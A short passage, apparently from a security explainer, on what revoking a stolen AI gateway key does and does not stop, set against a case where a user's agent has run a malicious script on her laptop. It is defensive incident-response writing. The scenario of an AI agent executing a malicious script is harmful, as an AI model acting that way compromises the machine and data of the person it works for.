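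The gateway can do only the first of these jobs, although its log helps with the fourth. If an outsider is using Maya's stolen gateway key from another machine, the first job stops the misuse of the models immediately, because every request has to pass the key check. If her agent has run a malicious script, the script no longer needs the model, so the outcome depends on how quickly someone can get control of her laptop.
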